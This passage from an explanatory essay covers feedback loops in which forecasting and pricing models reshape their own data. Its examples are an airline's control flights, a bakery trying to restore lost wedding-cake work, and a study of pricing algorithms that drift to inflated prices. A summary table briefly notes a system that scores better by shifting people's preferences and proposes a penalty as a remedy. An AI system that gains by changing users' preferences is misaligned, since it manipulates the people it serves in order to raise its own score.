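
Iberia's control flights served this purpose for nine months. Permanent control flights are harder to justify when budgets are set, particularly if the tool seems to be doing well.

Teams that chose a library or language because an assistant handled it well should write that reason down. Testing the choice again takes hours and a migration can take months, so most teams will keep what they have. The record is still useful for the next project, when there is nothing to migrate.

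### Undoing the change

How an organisation should reverse the change depends on whether the world changed or only the records did. The airline's customers remained willing to pay $400, so it can correct its model first and see the benefit within a few flights. But it also has to deal with the old data, because in Eijken's example it set its protection level from all the demand it had ever recorded. If it reserved every seat for one flight and then let the same software update itself, hundreds of bad records would pull the level straight back down.

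New experiments do not guarantee a correction either. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) studied firms that try random prices, then rely on a demand model that ignores their rivals. When the firms' prices happen to rise together, each firm loses few customers and concludes that people don't mind paying more. Prices can then settle well above the competitive level. They show that in a market with two firms, experimenting again around those settled prices leads back to inflated ones. The firms might be content with this result even though their customers would not be.

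The bakery has a harder problem, because its customers, its cake-maker and perhaps its supplier of sugar flowers have gone. If it starts by buying a better tool and training it on last year's smooth records, the tool will recommend no spare staff. If it advertises wedding cakes before it can make them, it will disappoint the same people twice. A more sensible order would be:

1. Stop retraining, save the old models and logs, and talk to the people who remember how the work was done. Some may be about to leave.
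2. Decide whose judgement counts on whether to go back, since those who miss the old work most may no longer be there to say so.
3. Rebuild the ability to do the work, including staff, skills and suppliers.
4. Invite the customers back, and record every request.
5. Refit or replace the model once the records cover the restored work, and let it advise before it decides.

The fourth step can lose money for a while. Suppose a spare member of staff costs $100 a week and a large order earns $1,500 before her wage is deducted. She pays for herself if a large order comes at least every 15 weeks. Orders used to come every ten weeks, for an average gain of $50 a week. If they come only every 30 weeks at first, the bakery loses $50 a week, and any model fitted to those weeks will correctly show that she is not worth employing. After half a year the bakery is down $1,300 and needs another half year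 of normal trade to recover it. The owner should decide in advance how long to wait, because the early losses will make it tempting to give up. Giving up may be right if the film studio has closed and the couples have found another baker they like.

This sequence is a proposal that follows from how the loss occurred. It rests on no trial of organisations that tried to go back.

### From finding to remedy

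| Finding | First remedy | Cost or likely failure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts ignore a decision that affects them | Make the decision an input, as choice-based models do | The new model may be wrong in another way | Simulations |
| The organisation no longer sees cases that could refute the model | Vary some decisions on purpose and compare results directly | Some worse decisions; a wrong model may misread the results | Proofs and simulations; one accidental field result |
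| The system scores better when people's preferences change | Penalise shifts beyond a trusted baseline | Less engagement; blocks some welcome changes | Simulation |
| The system gains through one known route | Score it as if that route had followed a default | Missed routes and side effects | Simulation |
| People avoid work the system cannot handle | Fund exceptions, use an outside measure, keep some units out | Idle time and forgone gains | Proposal; Iberia kept control flights during a trial |
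| A team chose a tool for its model support | Test again when the model changes | Switching may cost more than it saves | Proposal |
| The old work has gone and people want it back | Restore skills and demand before refitting | Losses while customers return | Proposal |
| Those affected knew what they would lose and still want the change | Keep it, and record why | Later staff may not share the view | Judgement |
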